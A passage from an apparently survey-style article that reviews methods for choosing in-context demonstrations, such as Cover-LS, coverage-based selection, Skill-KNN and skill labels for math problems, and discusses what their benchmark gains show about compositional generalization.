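P contains a tree's words, S contains its connected pieces, and C is the set of examples already chosen. With w_p = 100 and w_s = 1, covering the words always came first. Subtracting S(C) favours variety, because a piece already in the prompt adds nothing to the score. The last term favours simple examples. The researchers left out the preferences for variety and simplicity in the experiment in the table, then tested them separately. Each clearly helped with phrases moved from object to subject, where simple examples gave about 10 points more than complex ones, but neither made much difference to long chains or deep nesting.

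The score adds up how well the sentences match and how well the programs match, so the rule is in effect an oracle. The comparison with GPT2-Large is also uneven, because that model was trained on all 24,155 examples in the bank, while davinci saw ten per question. The experiment shows that the right ten examples can make a large difference, but it doesn't show that a user could find them.

Another of their tests suggests that the models' ability to compose depends on familiar words. When the researchers replaced the words in the programs with random letters, such as `MXR` for `CAT`, accuracy dropped sharply. The models also made more mistakes in placing brackets and commas, even though their placement doesn't depend on which words are used.

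### Predicting the structures first

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, replaced the oracle with a prediction. Their algorithm, Cover-LS, relies on the idea that it is easier to guess the pieces of a program than to write the whole program correctly. It works as follows:

1. A small T5 model, fine-tuned on the example bank, writes one or more candidate programs for the question, with placeholders for names and numbers.
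2. The algorithm lists every local structure in those candidates, from largest to smallest.
3. For the first structure on the list, it finds the examples that contain it and adds the one whose wording is closest to the question.
4. It crosses off all the structures in that example and removes every example with the same program template from the bank.
5. It moves to the next uncovered structure and continues until the prompt is full, starting the list again if necessary.

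One of their questions is about the most populous state that the Mississippi runs through. Its program is `largest_one(population_1(state(traverse_1(riverid("mississippi")))))`. Choosing demonstrations by wording could fill the prompt with questions about the Mississippi. Cover-LS could instead choose one example about the states that another river runs through and one about the most populous state. Together, the programs for those two examples contain most of this one.

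They tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and 24 demonstrations per prompt. One dataset has questions about US geography. Another has calendar requests, and its hardest tests require both creating events and looking up who works for whom. The bank contained 0, 8 or 32 examples that combined the two.

| Rule for choosing examples (% correct) | Geography, ordinary test | Geography, new templates | Calendar, 0 mixed examples | Calendar, 8 mixed | Calendar, 32 mixed |
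|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.7 | 49.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Similar wording | 86.3 | 78.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Cover the question's words | 89.0 | 82.1 | 35.3 | 51.0 | 69.7 |
| Cover predicted structures (Cover-LS) | 88.7 | 85.3 | 0.3 | 53.3 | 73.5 |
| Cover true structures (oracle) | 86.3 | 81.2 | 40.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |

Each figure averages three runs on 100 test questions, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but the large gaps are not. On the complete calendar test sets, Cover-LS scored 52.5% with 8 mixed examples, compared with 32.7% for choosing demonstrations by similar wording. With 32 mixed examples, the scores were 75.1% and 49.6%.

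The column with no mixed examples is the most informative about composition. Cover-LS failed there because T5 could not predict mixed programs, so Cover-LS looked for the wrong structures. The simpler rule of covering the question's words doesn't need a prediction, and with it Codex solved 35.3% of the questions. Since no example in the bank mixed the two areas, Codex must have joined them itself, unless it had already seen the dataset in training. The evidence is weaker with 8 or 32 mixed examples in the bank, because Cover-LS starts with the largest structures and may find an example that already joins the two areas.

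Levy and colleagues also measured what the prompts contained. In the test with 8 mixed examples, the examples chosen by similar wording covered 70% of the correct program's local structures, and those chosen by Cover-LS covered 87%. A third rule, which picks relevant examples that differ from one another without checking what the question needs, covered 76% and scored 44.0%. Its prompts had the most varied structures of the three, so variety alone can't explain why Cover-LS did better. Coverage of individual operations and names can't explain it either, because all three rules covered at least 93% of those.

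On one set of geography questions, however, coverage rose only from 69% to 73%, while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.4%. The rule that ignores what the question requires reached 77.8% accuracy, so variety among the demonstrations may explain most of the accuracy gain.

Training with demonstrations can also make a model worse at composing. When the researchers fine-tuned T5 with similar demonstrations in its prompts, it solved only 54.7% of geography questions with new templates, compared with 83.8% when they trained it without demonstrations. They think the model learned to copy because large parts of the answer were usually in the prompt during training. Training with demonstrations that shared only single symbols with the answer avoided the problem.

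### Covering a question without predicting its program

Cover-LS needs a model trained for each dataset. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, avoid this by covering the question itself. They represent each word by an embedding that depends on its sentence, so that "boss" in one question can match "manager" in another. If c(s, z) is the similarity between word s of the question and the closest word in example z, the coverage of a set Z of examples is

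setcov(x, Z) = Σ_s max_{z ∈ Z} c(s, z)

Each word counts only once, at its best match in the set. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that raises this sum the most. The sum is submodular, which means roughly that an example adds less the more the set already covers. This property guarantees that the algorithm's choice comes within a constant factor of the best possible set.

One test request is "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". For simplicity, we can treat the meeting with Jim, the manager and the day as its three parts. Suppose two near-identical examples about meeting Jim tomorrow each match these parts at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.0. A third example, about a meeting next week with Doug and his boss, matches at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. Ranking the examples separately picks the two about Jim, which together still cover only 2.0, counting the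 best match for each part. Choosing them as a set picks one example about Jim and the one about Doug, which together cover 2.7.

With eight demonstrations, Codex averaged 20.7% across the semantic parsing tests when the demonstrations were random and 53.4% when they were chosen by ordinary embedding similarity. Ranking demonstrations individually with the word-by-word measure raised the average to 61.2%, and using the same measure to choose them as a set raised it to 70.3%.

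The last step isolates the effect of coverage, and nearly all of the gain was on new combinations. On ordinary calendar requests, choosing demonstrations as a set raised accuracy from 72.5% to 75.7%. On requests that mixed the two areas, with 32 mixed examples available, accuracy nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61.2%. Gupta and colleagues report a gain of 49 points on the mixed requests, but they compare against embedding similarity, which scored 11.9%, and much of that gain comes from a better measure of similarity.

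Choosing demonstrations for coverage can also lower accuracy. On a sentiment classification task, where an answer doesn't have to combine several operations, choosing them as a set cut a small model's accuracy from 90.9% to 61.5%. The algorithm picks examples that add new information, so it can pass over the most relevant ones.

### Matching examples by a description of the skill

*Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Skill-KNN, which describes in words the skills each question requires. The researchers wrote descriptions for 16 examples and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write similar ones for every question in the bank and the test set. One question asks how many different colleges the players of the Columbus Crew, a football club, come from. According to its description, one needs to "join two tables and count the number of distinct values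 in the column". The description doesn't mention football or colleges, so the question can match one about hospitals or films.

The method then picks the four examples whose description embeddings are most similar to the test question's. The descriptions don't go into the prompt. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo's descriptions sometimes changed with the order of the 16 demonstrations, the researchers generated five for each question. One variant averages each question's five embeddings, and another compares two questions by their closest pair of descriptions.

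The main tests used two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and the two easiest kinds of new combination in COGS. Spider's test questions are about databases that don't appear in its example bank. The table shows results for OpenAI's text-chat-davinci-002.

| Rule for choosing examples (% correct) | Spider | COGS, word in new role | COGS, verb in new pattern | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
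| Random | 72.9 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 35.7 |
| Best wording-based rule | 74.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| Best version of Skill-KNN | 78.3 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 38.9 |
| Oracle, similar program (Target-KNN) | 78.6 | 86.8 | 83.2 | 41.7 |
| Oracle, matching program outline | 79.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 40.8 |

The Skill-KNN row takes the best of six versions in each column, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. A fairer comparison keeps the embedding model the same and changes only its input text. Replacing questions with descriptions raised accuracy on Spider from 73.0% to 76.8% with one embedding model and from 72.8% to 77.1% with another. Part of this gain may come from extra information, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the database's tables and columns when it wrote the descriptions, while the wording-based rules used only the question.

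On BIRD, the best version of Skill-KNN beat the best wording-based rule by only 0.6 points, or about nine questions out of 1,534. The choice of examples matters about as much on BIRD as on Spider, since the Target-KNN oracle beat random choice by 6.0 points on BIRD and 5.7 on Spider. But Skill-KNN recovered nearly all of that gain on Spider and only about half on BIRD. Perhaps a one-sentence description of operations leaves out too much for BIRD, which has large, realistic databases and questions that depend on outside knowledge the descriptions don't mention.

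Skill-KNN beat the oracle method, Target-KNN, by a wide margin on COGS. An and colleagues suggest that the oracle's examples are too much alike. On Spider, its four examples came from 2.2 different databases on average, compared with 2.8 for Skill-KNN.

When the researchers checked 100 of the descriptions, 86 were correct, 12 needed small changes and 2 were wrong. The method also helped a stronger model, GPT-4. It scored 76.1% on Spider with random examples, 76.7% with examples chosen for similar wording, and between 81.3% and 82.7% with Skill-KNN.

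### Which principle tests composition

Skill-KNN and the coverage methods select different kinds of examples. For a question that needs a join and a count of distinct values, Skill-KNN ideally finds four examples that each need both. The model can then follow a complete pattern and substitute new tables and columns. A gain from Skill-KNN is therefore good evidence that a demonstration's operations matter more than its topic, but weak evidence that the model can combine skills shown in separate examples.

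Choosing demonstrations for coverage is useful when no single example contains the whole combination of skills. One demonstration can show the join and another the count, and the model has to connect them. Of the two principles, only coverage tests composition, and only when the bank lacks the full combination. Codex's 35.3% on mixed calendar requests was measured under this condition, whereas the high scores on ordinary geography questions were not, because a single example may already have the right template.

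Demonstrations with better coverage can make a test of composition easier. If the rule for choosing demonstrations favours large structures, the model has fewer connections to work out, and in the extreme case it can copy a complete solution from a demonstration. This helps if the goal is the highest accuracy, but a researcher who wants to measure composition has to prevent it.

### Splitting the examples into fragments

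Whole examples chosen to cover several structures also bring in parts that the question doesn't need. Kothyari, Sarawagi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances*, remove these parts with SCUD4ICL. This method cuts each program in the bank into subtrees and has GPT-4 write a matching request for each, using as much of the original wording as possible. For example, a long request to book a conference room with several named people on Friday the 10th at 9 AM yields the fragment "book a meeting for Friday the 10 th at 9 AM", paired with only the code for that fragment.

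In one experiment, this turned 71 calendar examples into a bank of 296. The selection rule still picks examples that together cover the words of the question, but it never picks both a fragment and a larger piece that contains it. The table compares SCUD4ICL with Cover-LS, each using five demonstrations.

| Test (% correct) | Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
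| Calendar requests | Cover-LS | 42.4 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 48.2 |
| | SCUD4ICL | 45.8 | 54.2 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| Geography, longer programs | Cover-LS | 50.9 | 73.6 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| | SCUD4ICL | 59.2 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Geography, new templates | Cover-LS | 86.5 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| | SCUD4ICL | 87.7 | 89.8 | 74.3 | 58.9 |

Fragments helped every model when the test programs were longer than those in the bank. On other tests the results varied, and Llama 3 often did worse with fragments. When given ten demonstrations instead of five, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on calendar requests with fragments (65.4%) than without them (67.6%).

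To test whether irrelevant parts distract the model, Kothyari and colleagues replaced each chosen fragment with the full example it came from. GPT-4o's accuracy on calendar requests fell from 54.2% to 50.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 45.8% to 42.5%. So trimming helps once the examples have been chosen. But GPT-4o scored 54.1% with whole examples picked by Cover-LS, so for this model, trimming only made up for a worse choice of examples.

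The wording of the fragments also matters. Most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the short requests without following the original sentences, even though the code fragments were the same. The researchers had left simple programs out of the bank, which makes splitting more useful than it would be if the bank already contained short examples.

### Does selection still help newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that OpenAI has since retired. *Text2SQL-Flow* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has one of the most complete later comparisons, using GPT-4o with five examples per prompt.

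| Rule for choosing examples (% correct) | BIRD | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| Random | 56.6 | 69.7 |
| Similar wording | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Similar wording, topic words masked | 59.0 | 72.7 |
| Retriever trained to match questions with SQL | 61.0 | 73.6 |
| Oracle | 61.8 | 75.4 |

Selection still helped, but random examples provided about 40% of the oracle's gain. Masking the topic words, so that the comparison depends mostly on the form of the question, worked almost as well on average as training a retriever. The masking comes from an earlier system, DAIL-SQL. As the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) explains, DAIL-SQL also drafts a query first and then looks for examples with a similar outline, much as Cover-LS does with predicted structures.

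Examples can also help in ways that have little to do with skills. *Pi-SQL* (2025) tested several SQL-writing systems on BIRD without their examples. CHESS lost 24 points, while others stayed fairly stable. The systems that lost the most have their own rules for building queries, and their models needed the examples to learn those rules.

Strong models may need less help from demonstrations. In *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025), three hand-written examples raised GPT-4o's average score from 62.6% to 64.7%. *LLMSQL* (2025) reports that five fixed examples helped small models a great deal, but DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 88.4% without examples to 86.6% with them. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, since the score without examples comes from only 1,000 questions. Neither study chose examples to suit each question, so their results don't rule out a benefit from better selection.

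Models may also fail to use a suitable example. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) gave models the three solved questions most similar to each new one. One of the three probably had the right query template, yet most models improved only modestly. Accuracy rose much more when the system chose a template and instructed the model to follow it. A small gain from skill-based selection therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, because the model may not have identified which demonstration to follow.

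Recent models still make mistakes when querying specialized databases. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, wrote 110 questions for a catalogue of objects in the night sky. With a step-by-step prompting system, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved exactly the right objects for 97% of the simple questions but only 59% of the hard ones.

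## Does choosing demonstrations by skill help in mathematics?

Matching demonstrations to a mathematics problem by skill requires labeling the problem's skills first, because the problem doesn't come with a program that lists its operations. Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 label the skills, and choosing demonstrations by those labels raised GPT-4's accuracy on competition problems by 3.6 percentage points over choosing them by topic. Newer small models gained little or nothing from similar labels, and some reasoning models do better without demonstrations.

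### How GPT-4 labels the problems

The skill names GPT-4 first gives the training problems are often too specific to reuse. One problem is to find the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area and perimeter are the same number. GPT-4 named the skill `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation`, which would fit almost no other problem.

GPT-4 therefore merges the names into broader skills and relabels every training problem from the shorter list. The triangle problem's new label is `understanding_of_triangles`. The 117 broader skills for the MATH competition problems are divided among seven subjects, with 11 to 23 skills each. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, merging reduces about 500 names to 22.

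At test time, the model gets the list of skills and picks the one most needed for the new problem. A program then randomly selects solved training problems labeled with that skill for the prompt (eight in the main experiments), so their wording needn't resemble the test problem's.

### Skill against topic

The main test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and all 5,000 test problems in MATH.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
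|---|---|
| The same standard examples for every problem | 42.2 |
| Examples with long, complex solutions | 50.3 |
| Examples on the same topic | 50.3 |
| Examples with the same skill label | 53.9 |

Didolkar and colleagues emphasize that skill-matched examples gain nearly 12 points over the standard examples, but topic-matched examples are a fairer baseline. The standard examples differ from skill-matched ones in many ways, including subject and style. Topic-matched examples share the test problem's subject, such as algebra or geometry, so they differ from skill-matched ones mainly in how finely the labels divide the problems. Matching by topic gives about 70% of the gain over the standard examples, and so does choosing examples with long solutions, regardless of skill.

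The remaining 3.6 points equal about 180 more problems solved, too many to explain by chance. Skill matching also beat topic matching in all seven subjects, with gains from 2.3 points in geometry to 5.2 in algebra.

The evidence from GSM8K is weaker. GPT-4 scored 93.0% with standard examples, 92.9% with random ones and 94.3% with skill-matched ones. The gain over random examples is about 19 problems out of 1,319, which could be due to chance. Skill-matched examples did better than random ones on 11 of 18 skills.

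GPT-4's skill labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model that could not have produced them itself. When the researchers asked Mixtral to sort skill names into groups, it put them all in one. With GPT-4's labels, its accuracy on MATH was 28.4% with skill-matched examples, compared with 26.1% with topic-matched ones. When it took the most common of four answers, the figures were 32.4% and 30.8%.

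The paper presents the labels as evidence of "metacognitive knowledge", meaning that GPT-4 knows something about its own reasoning. The gain doesn't require such knowledge. A teacher who knew nothing about how GPT-4 works might produce equally useful labels by sorting the problems by textbook chapter.

### Why one label does not test composition

Each problem has only one skill label, so all the examples in a prompt share that skill, and any other skill the problem needs appears in them only by chance. As with Skill-KNN, a single example may also combine all the skills the problem needs, which leaves the model nothing to combine.

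A single skill label may not cover everything a problem requires, as one of GPT-4's mistakes shows. GPT-4 was asked how many diagonals a convex hexagon has. Each of the six corners connects by a diagonal to three others, which gives 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. With examples labelled as counting and number theory, GPT-4 multiplied and halved correctly but got the geometry wrong: it thought each corner had four diagonals, and answered 12. With topic-matched examples, it got the right answer.

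Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort mistakes into errors in the main skill, errors in secondary skills and errors in calculation. They expected skill matching to reduce mainly the first kind, but all three became less common. This makes it less certain that matching the skill explains the improvement, because examples that also help with calculation may be better in general. The researchers acknowledge that problems often combine a main skill with secondary ones, and leave assigning multiple skill labels per problem to later work.

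### Skills learned without labels

Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Latent Skill Discovery for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), avoid naming skills altogether. They treat a skill as a hidden list of numbers, z, that influences how someone solves a problem. If Q is the question and R the written solution, they assume that

P(R | Q) = ∫ P(R | z, Q) P(z | Q) dz

For a question about how many apples Alice and Bob have in total, one value of z might stand for addition and another for subtraction. P(z | Q) is the chance of choosing skill z for question Q, and P(R | z, Q) is the chance of then writing solution R.

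The method trains three small neural networks on the example bank. One computes z from a question and its solution, another predicts z from the question alone, and the third reconstructs the solution's embedding from z and the question. For a new question, the method predicts z and picks the examples whose z is closest to that prediction. Neither the training nor the selection requires labels or a large language model.

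The table compares this method with choosing examples at random and with choosing them by question similarity. TabMWP is a set of word problems about tables.

| Model (% correct) | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, similar question | GSM8K, learned skill | TabMWP, random | TabMWP, similar question | TabMWP, learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 62.4 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
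| text-davinci-003 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Claude 2 | 86.9 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Falcon 40B | 38.8 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 45.7 | 51.9 | 57.7 |

The choice of examples matters a lot on TabMWP and very little on GSM8K. Even an oracle that picked the examples with the most similar solutions beat random choice on GSM8K by at most 1.6 points. Perhaps GSM8K problems draw on so few arithmetic skills that almost any example shows the right ones. This would also explain why GPT-4 gained so little there from skill labels.

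Didolkar and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.0% on GSM8K with their labels and 76.8% with this method. The 76.8% matches the figure in the table, where random examples scored 75.7%. Without a random-example score from their own set-up, we can't tell whether the gap comes from the labels or from the prompts, the number of examples or the version of the model.

It is also unclear whether z represents a skill. It is trained to help reconstruct a solution's embedding, so it may capture the solution's subject or layout. Xu and colleagues allow for this by describing skills as an abstraction over the formats, topics and knowledge that solutions contain. With such a broad definition, we can't tell from their gains whether a shared skill or a shared format helped.

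### Several labels per problem

In *AdaptMI*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to give each problem up to five skill labels from essentially the same skill lists for MATH. The prompt contained one randomly chosen example for each label. If a problem had fewer than five labels, extra examples of the first skill brought the total to five.

One problem asks for the last digit of 3¹ + 3³ + 3⁵ + … + 3²⁰⁰⁹. GPT-4o mini labelled it with the skills exponentiation, modular arithmetic and sequence analysis. The last digits of the terms alternate between 3 and 7, so each pair of neighbouring terms adds to a number ending in 0. There are 1,005 terms, which leaves one unpaired term ending in 3, so the answer is 3. The prompt for this problem would have three examples on exponentiation and one on each of the other two skills.

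This comes closer to testing composition because different examples can supply different skills. But an example chosen for one skill label may also need the others, and the method doesn't prevent the prompt from including an example that combines them all.

The researchers tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families with five examples per prompt.

| Model (% correct) | MATH, fixed | MATH, random | MATH, skill | GSM8K, fixed | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, skill |
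|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 52.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Llama 1B | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 26.8 | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3B | 46.2 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 71.7 |

Choosing examples by skill did not consistently improve scores. On MATH, every model scored within a point of its result with fixed examples. On GSM8K, choosing by skill lowered the scores of three of the five models by at least 4 points.

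He, Panigrahi and colleagues attribute this to the models' size, since small models are worse at learning from a prompt. But Mixtral gained from skill labels although it solved only about half as many MATH problems as the smallest Qwen model, so being weak at mathematics does not by itself stop a model from benefiting. The two studies also differ in the number of labels per problem, the model that wrote the labels and the baseline. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models had been trained on so many similar problems that examples added little.

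### Does skill matching help only on difficult problems?

A flat average can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. To check for this, the researchers first ran each model with the fixed examples. A reward model, a separate model trained to grade solutions step by step, then scored the answers. A question counted as difficult if the score for the final step or any earlier step, or the average score across steps, was too low, and as easy otherwise.

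Skill-based examples seemed to help on difficult questions and hurt on easy ones. For Qwen 1.5B, they raised accuracy on difficult questions in all seven MATH subjects, with gains ranging from 0.4 points in intermediate algebra to 10.4 in prealgebra. They lowered accuracy on easy questions in all seven, with losses ranging from 4.9 points in geometry to 17.7 in counting and probability.

The researchers' explanation is that unnecessary examples make a small model overthink. In one question, a point has two negative coordinates and lies 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from (8, 3). Below the axis, (20, −6) and (−4, −6) both fit the distances, but only the second has two negative coordinates. Qwen 7B chose the second point when given the fixed examples. When given examples of algebraic skills, it found both points but overlooked the requirement that both coordinates be negative and guessed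 wrong.

Part of the split would appear even if the choice of examples made no difference, because of regression to the mean. Some questions land in the difficult group because the fixed prompt happened to hurt the model's performance on them, and some land in the easy group because it happened to help. With any other prompt, the model will tend to do better on the difficult group and worse on the easy one.

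If we define difficult questions as those a model misses without examples, adding examples can seem to help greatly on them even when total accuracy barely changes. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with no examples and with eight. It made 183 errors without examples and 182 with them, but only 91 of the errors were on the same questions. If the 183 questions it missed without examples are "difficult" and the rest are "easy", the eight examples seem to raise accuracy from 0% to 50% on difficult questions and lower it from 100% to 92% on easy ones.

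The random examples in AdaptMI can be used to estimate how much choosing examples by skill helps, because they are not matched to the skills a problem needs. The next table gives simple averages over the seven MATH subjects.

| Model and questions (% correct) | Fixed | Random | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, difficult | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, easy | 87.1 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 3B, difficult | 44.1 | 45.0 | 46.6 |
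| Qwen 3B, easy | 90.1 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B, difficult | 61.6 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 7B, easy | 94.3 | 94.1 | 92.0 |

For Qwen 1.5B, random examples reproduce about a quarter of the gain that skill-matched examples bring on difficult questions and nearly a third of the loss on easy ones. For Qwen 3B, they reproduce about a third of the gain and all of the loss, so there is no sign that skill matching itself harms this model. For Qwen 7B, random examples change almost nothing, so they don't explain the gain and loss of about 2 points each.

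Random examples may not remove all of the regression to the mean, however, because the effect is stronger the more a new prompt changes which questions the model gets right. If skill-based prompts change this more than random ones do, they will show a bigger gain on difficult questions and a bigger loss on easy ones without teaching the model anything. Qwen 1.5B's overall score barely changed, which is compatible with this explanation.

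A better test would judge difficulty from a separate run, as the researchers did for Qwen 3B by sorting questions by how many attempts the model needed to solve them without any examples. Skill-based examples did worse than fixed ones at the two easiest levels and better at the other three. This is stronger evidence for a real difference, because the levels didn't depend on either of the prompts being compared. But when the researchers used the difficulty levels that come with MATH, the difference almost disappeared. They argue, plausibly, that a model's own attempts are a better guide to which questions are hard for it. If so, the effect is hard to exploit without running the model first.

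AdaptMI keeps the fixed examples for easy questions and switches to skill-based ones for difficult questions. On MATH, the three Qwen models scored 56.4%, 67.8% and 75.9%, 1.2 to 3.6 points more than with fixed examples throughout. Some of this gain comes from giving the model a second try at questions it probably got wrong. Judging from the published averages, a second try with random examples would have given about 53.7%, 66.9% and 74.8%, so choosing the new examples by skill adds roughly 1 to 3 points. Taking the most common of five answers with fixed examples did about as well as AdaptMI, with 56.9%, 68.9% and 75.1%, and needs no labels.

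### What a gain can show

If skill-matched examples work better than topic-matched ones, the skill labels contain information about which examples will help. Showing that the shared skill is the reason requires further controls.

| Rival explanation | Control that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| The examples are just similar problems | Compare them with examples that are equally similar to the test problem but need a different skill |
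| The examples share the right format | Keep the layout and form of the answers, but replace the reasoning with reasoning that uses another skill |
| The labelling model helps | Have the tested model write all the labels, and also test the label without any examples |

The first explanation is a serious possibility for MATH. When Didolkar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for sin 210°, the skill-matched examples included sin 510° and tan(−3645°). These share a skill with the question, but they are also nearly the same exercise with different numbers, so GPT-4 could follow them almost line by line. Xu and colleagues partly address this by including a baseline that chooses examples with similar questions, which their method clearly beat on TabMWP. But that baseline doesn't hold similarity constant, since examples with similar solutions may also be closer to the test problem in ways that the question's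 embedding misses.

Skill-matched examples could help by showing the format of the answer, because problems that need the same skill often have answers of the same form. Someone who has just seen three problems on base conversion, for example, knows how to write the base in the answer. One GPT-4 result is evidence against format being the whole explanation. On 500 MATH problems, GPT-4 wrote Python programs to compute the answers. It scored 52.0% with four standard examples written in code, and 59.3% when skill-matched examples in ordinary prose replaced three of them. Accuracy rose even though the new examples looked less like the programs GPT-4 had to write. However, this test had no random or topic-matched prose examples, so it doesn't show that matching by skill caused the improvement.

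The labelling model's help is clearest with Mixtral, because a stronger model, GPT-4, labelled every test problem by skill. GPT-4 also labelled the problems for its own test, so help from a stronger model can't explain GPT-4's gain over topic matching. Label quality still matters, since GPT-4 scored 51.9% on MATH with labels from GPT-3.5 and kept less than half of that gain.

In a variant called AdaptMI+, GPT-4o mini reads the tested model's failed answer and identifies what went wrong and which skills were missing. The new examples cover only those skills. This raised the Qwen models' scores to 57.2%, 69.1% and 76.7%. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4o mini's diagnosis, though the diagnosis is apparently not enough on its own. Qwen 7B scored 74.4% when given written criticism and hints instead of new examples, slightly below its score with fixed examples.

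Even if a gain remained under all these controls, it would not show whether the examples taught the model a new skill or reminded it of one it already had. It also would not show whether the model combined skills.

### Do newer models still need examples?

These comparisons all test one set of examples against another, so they don't show whether the model needs examples at all. Several newer models apparently don't need them.

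Cheng and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples on GSM8K and MATH, using models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They found that common test programs can misgrade GSM8K answers. These programs take the last number in the output as the answer, but a model given no examples often puts its answer in a box and then keeps writing. When the researchers graded the boxed number instead, prompts without examples did best.

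They then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity, variety and solution length. For the stronger models, none reliably beat the prompt without examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference, especially for the largest Qwen model. The examples had apparently helped mainly by showing the model how to present its answer, which is the simplest form of the format explanation.

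Examples clearly helped older models such as Llama 2 7B, and some very small newer ones. This may explain why skill matching helped GPT-4 in 2023 but not the Qwen models in AdaptMI. None of the seven methods used skill labels, so the study doesn't rule out that such labels help. But studies of skill matching should now have to show that it works better than a prompt with no examples.

Examples can substantially lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models closely matched example problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

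The harm seems to come partly from the model copying details of the example in the prompt. In one test problem, people sit in a row of 16 chairs, and nobody may have neighbours on both sides. Two people may sit side by side, but not three. The example involved a similar arrangement that did not allow even two neighbours. The model copied that rule instead of using the skill the example demonstrated, which was to list the forbidden patterns, and so it solved the wrong problem.

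The same researchers got better results by separating the skill from the example. The model compares the example problem with the new one, writes down which techniques carry over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the example's solution. With this method, GPT-4.1 rose from 34% to 48% on AIME 2025, and OpenAI's o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The method takes several extra steps, but the researchers report that it also beat other ways of using more computation. So the examples contained useful information that the models couldn't extract while also solving the problem.

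*Latent Reward Steering*, a 2026 study of a different technique, also found that prompts with examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores on several benchmarks. It attributes such losses to training, since reasoning models already write out their steps without prompting. Some of the losses are tiny. An instruction to reason step by step lowered the model's AIME 2025 score by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

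A short description of a skill may suit reasoning models better than a solved example. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 1,000 MATH problems, review its solutions and write down reusable "behaviors", each with a name and a one-line instruction. One instruction is to use P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) to avoid double counting.

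The model used this rule to find the chance that the product of two dice rolls is a multiple of 5. Each die shows a 5 in 6 of the 36 outcomes, and both show a 5 in 1 outcome, so the chance is (6 + 6 − 1)/36 = 11/36. The behavior's name appeared in the model's reasoning at the step that required the behavior.

With a list of behaviors in the prompt, models used up to 46% fewer tokens and were about as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. For MATH, the list contained every behavior from the problem's subject, about 90 to 140, so the model had to find the relevant ones itself. For AIME, a program picked the 40 behaviors whose embeddings were closest to the question's. The benefit was mostly shorter reasoning, which makes sense if the model already had the skills and the list only saved it from deriving them again.

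The experiment had no condition with random behaviors, so it doesn't show that the match between behavior and problem matters. A long list of crisp instructions might encourage any model to be brief. In a further test, the model retried AIME problems with behaviors from its own earlier attempts and scored up to 10% higher than when it criticized and revised an earlier solution. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the behaviors either, because they came from 16 attempts at each problem, while the revision started from one.

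## Can a model combine skills that the prompt shows separately?

Experiments on choosing demonstrations rarely show whether a model can combine skills it has seen separately. Other researchers have tested this more directly, with prompts that show each skill on its own. Models usually do well if the prompt also shows how to combine the skills, and often fail if it doesn't.

### Naming the skill at every step

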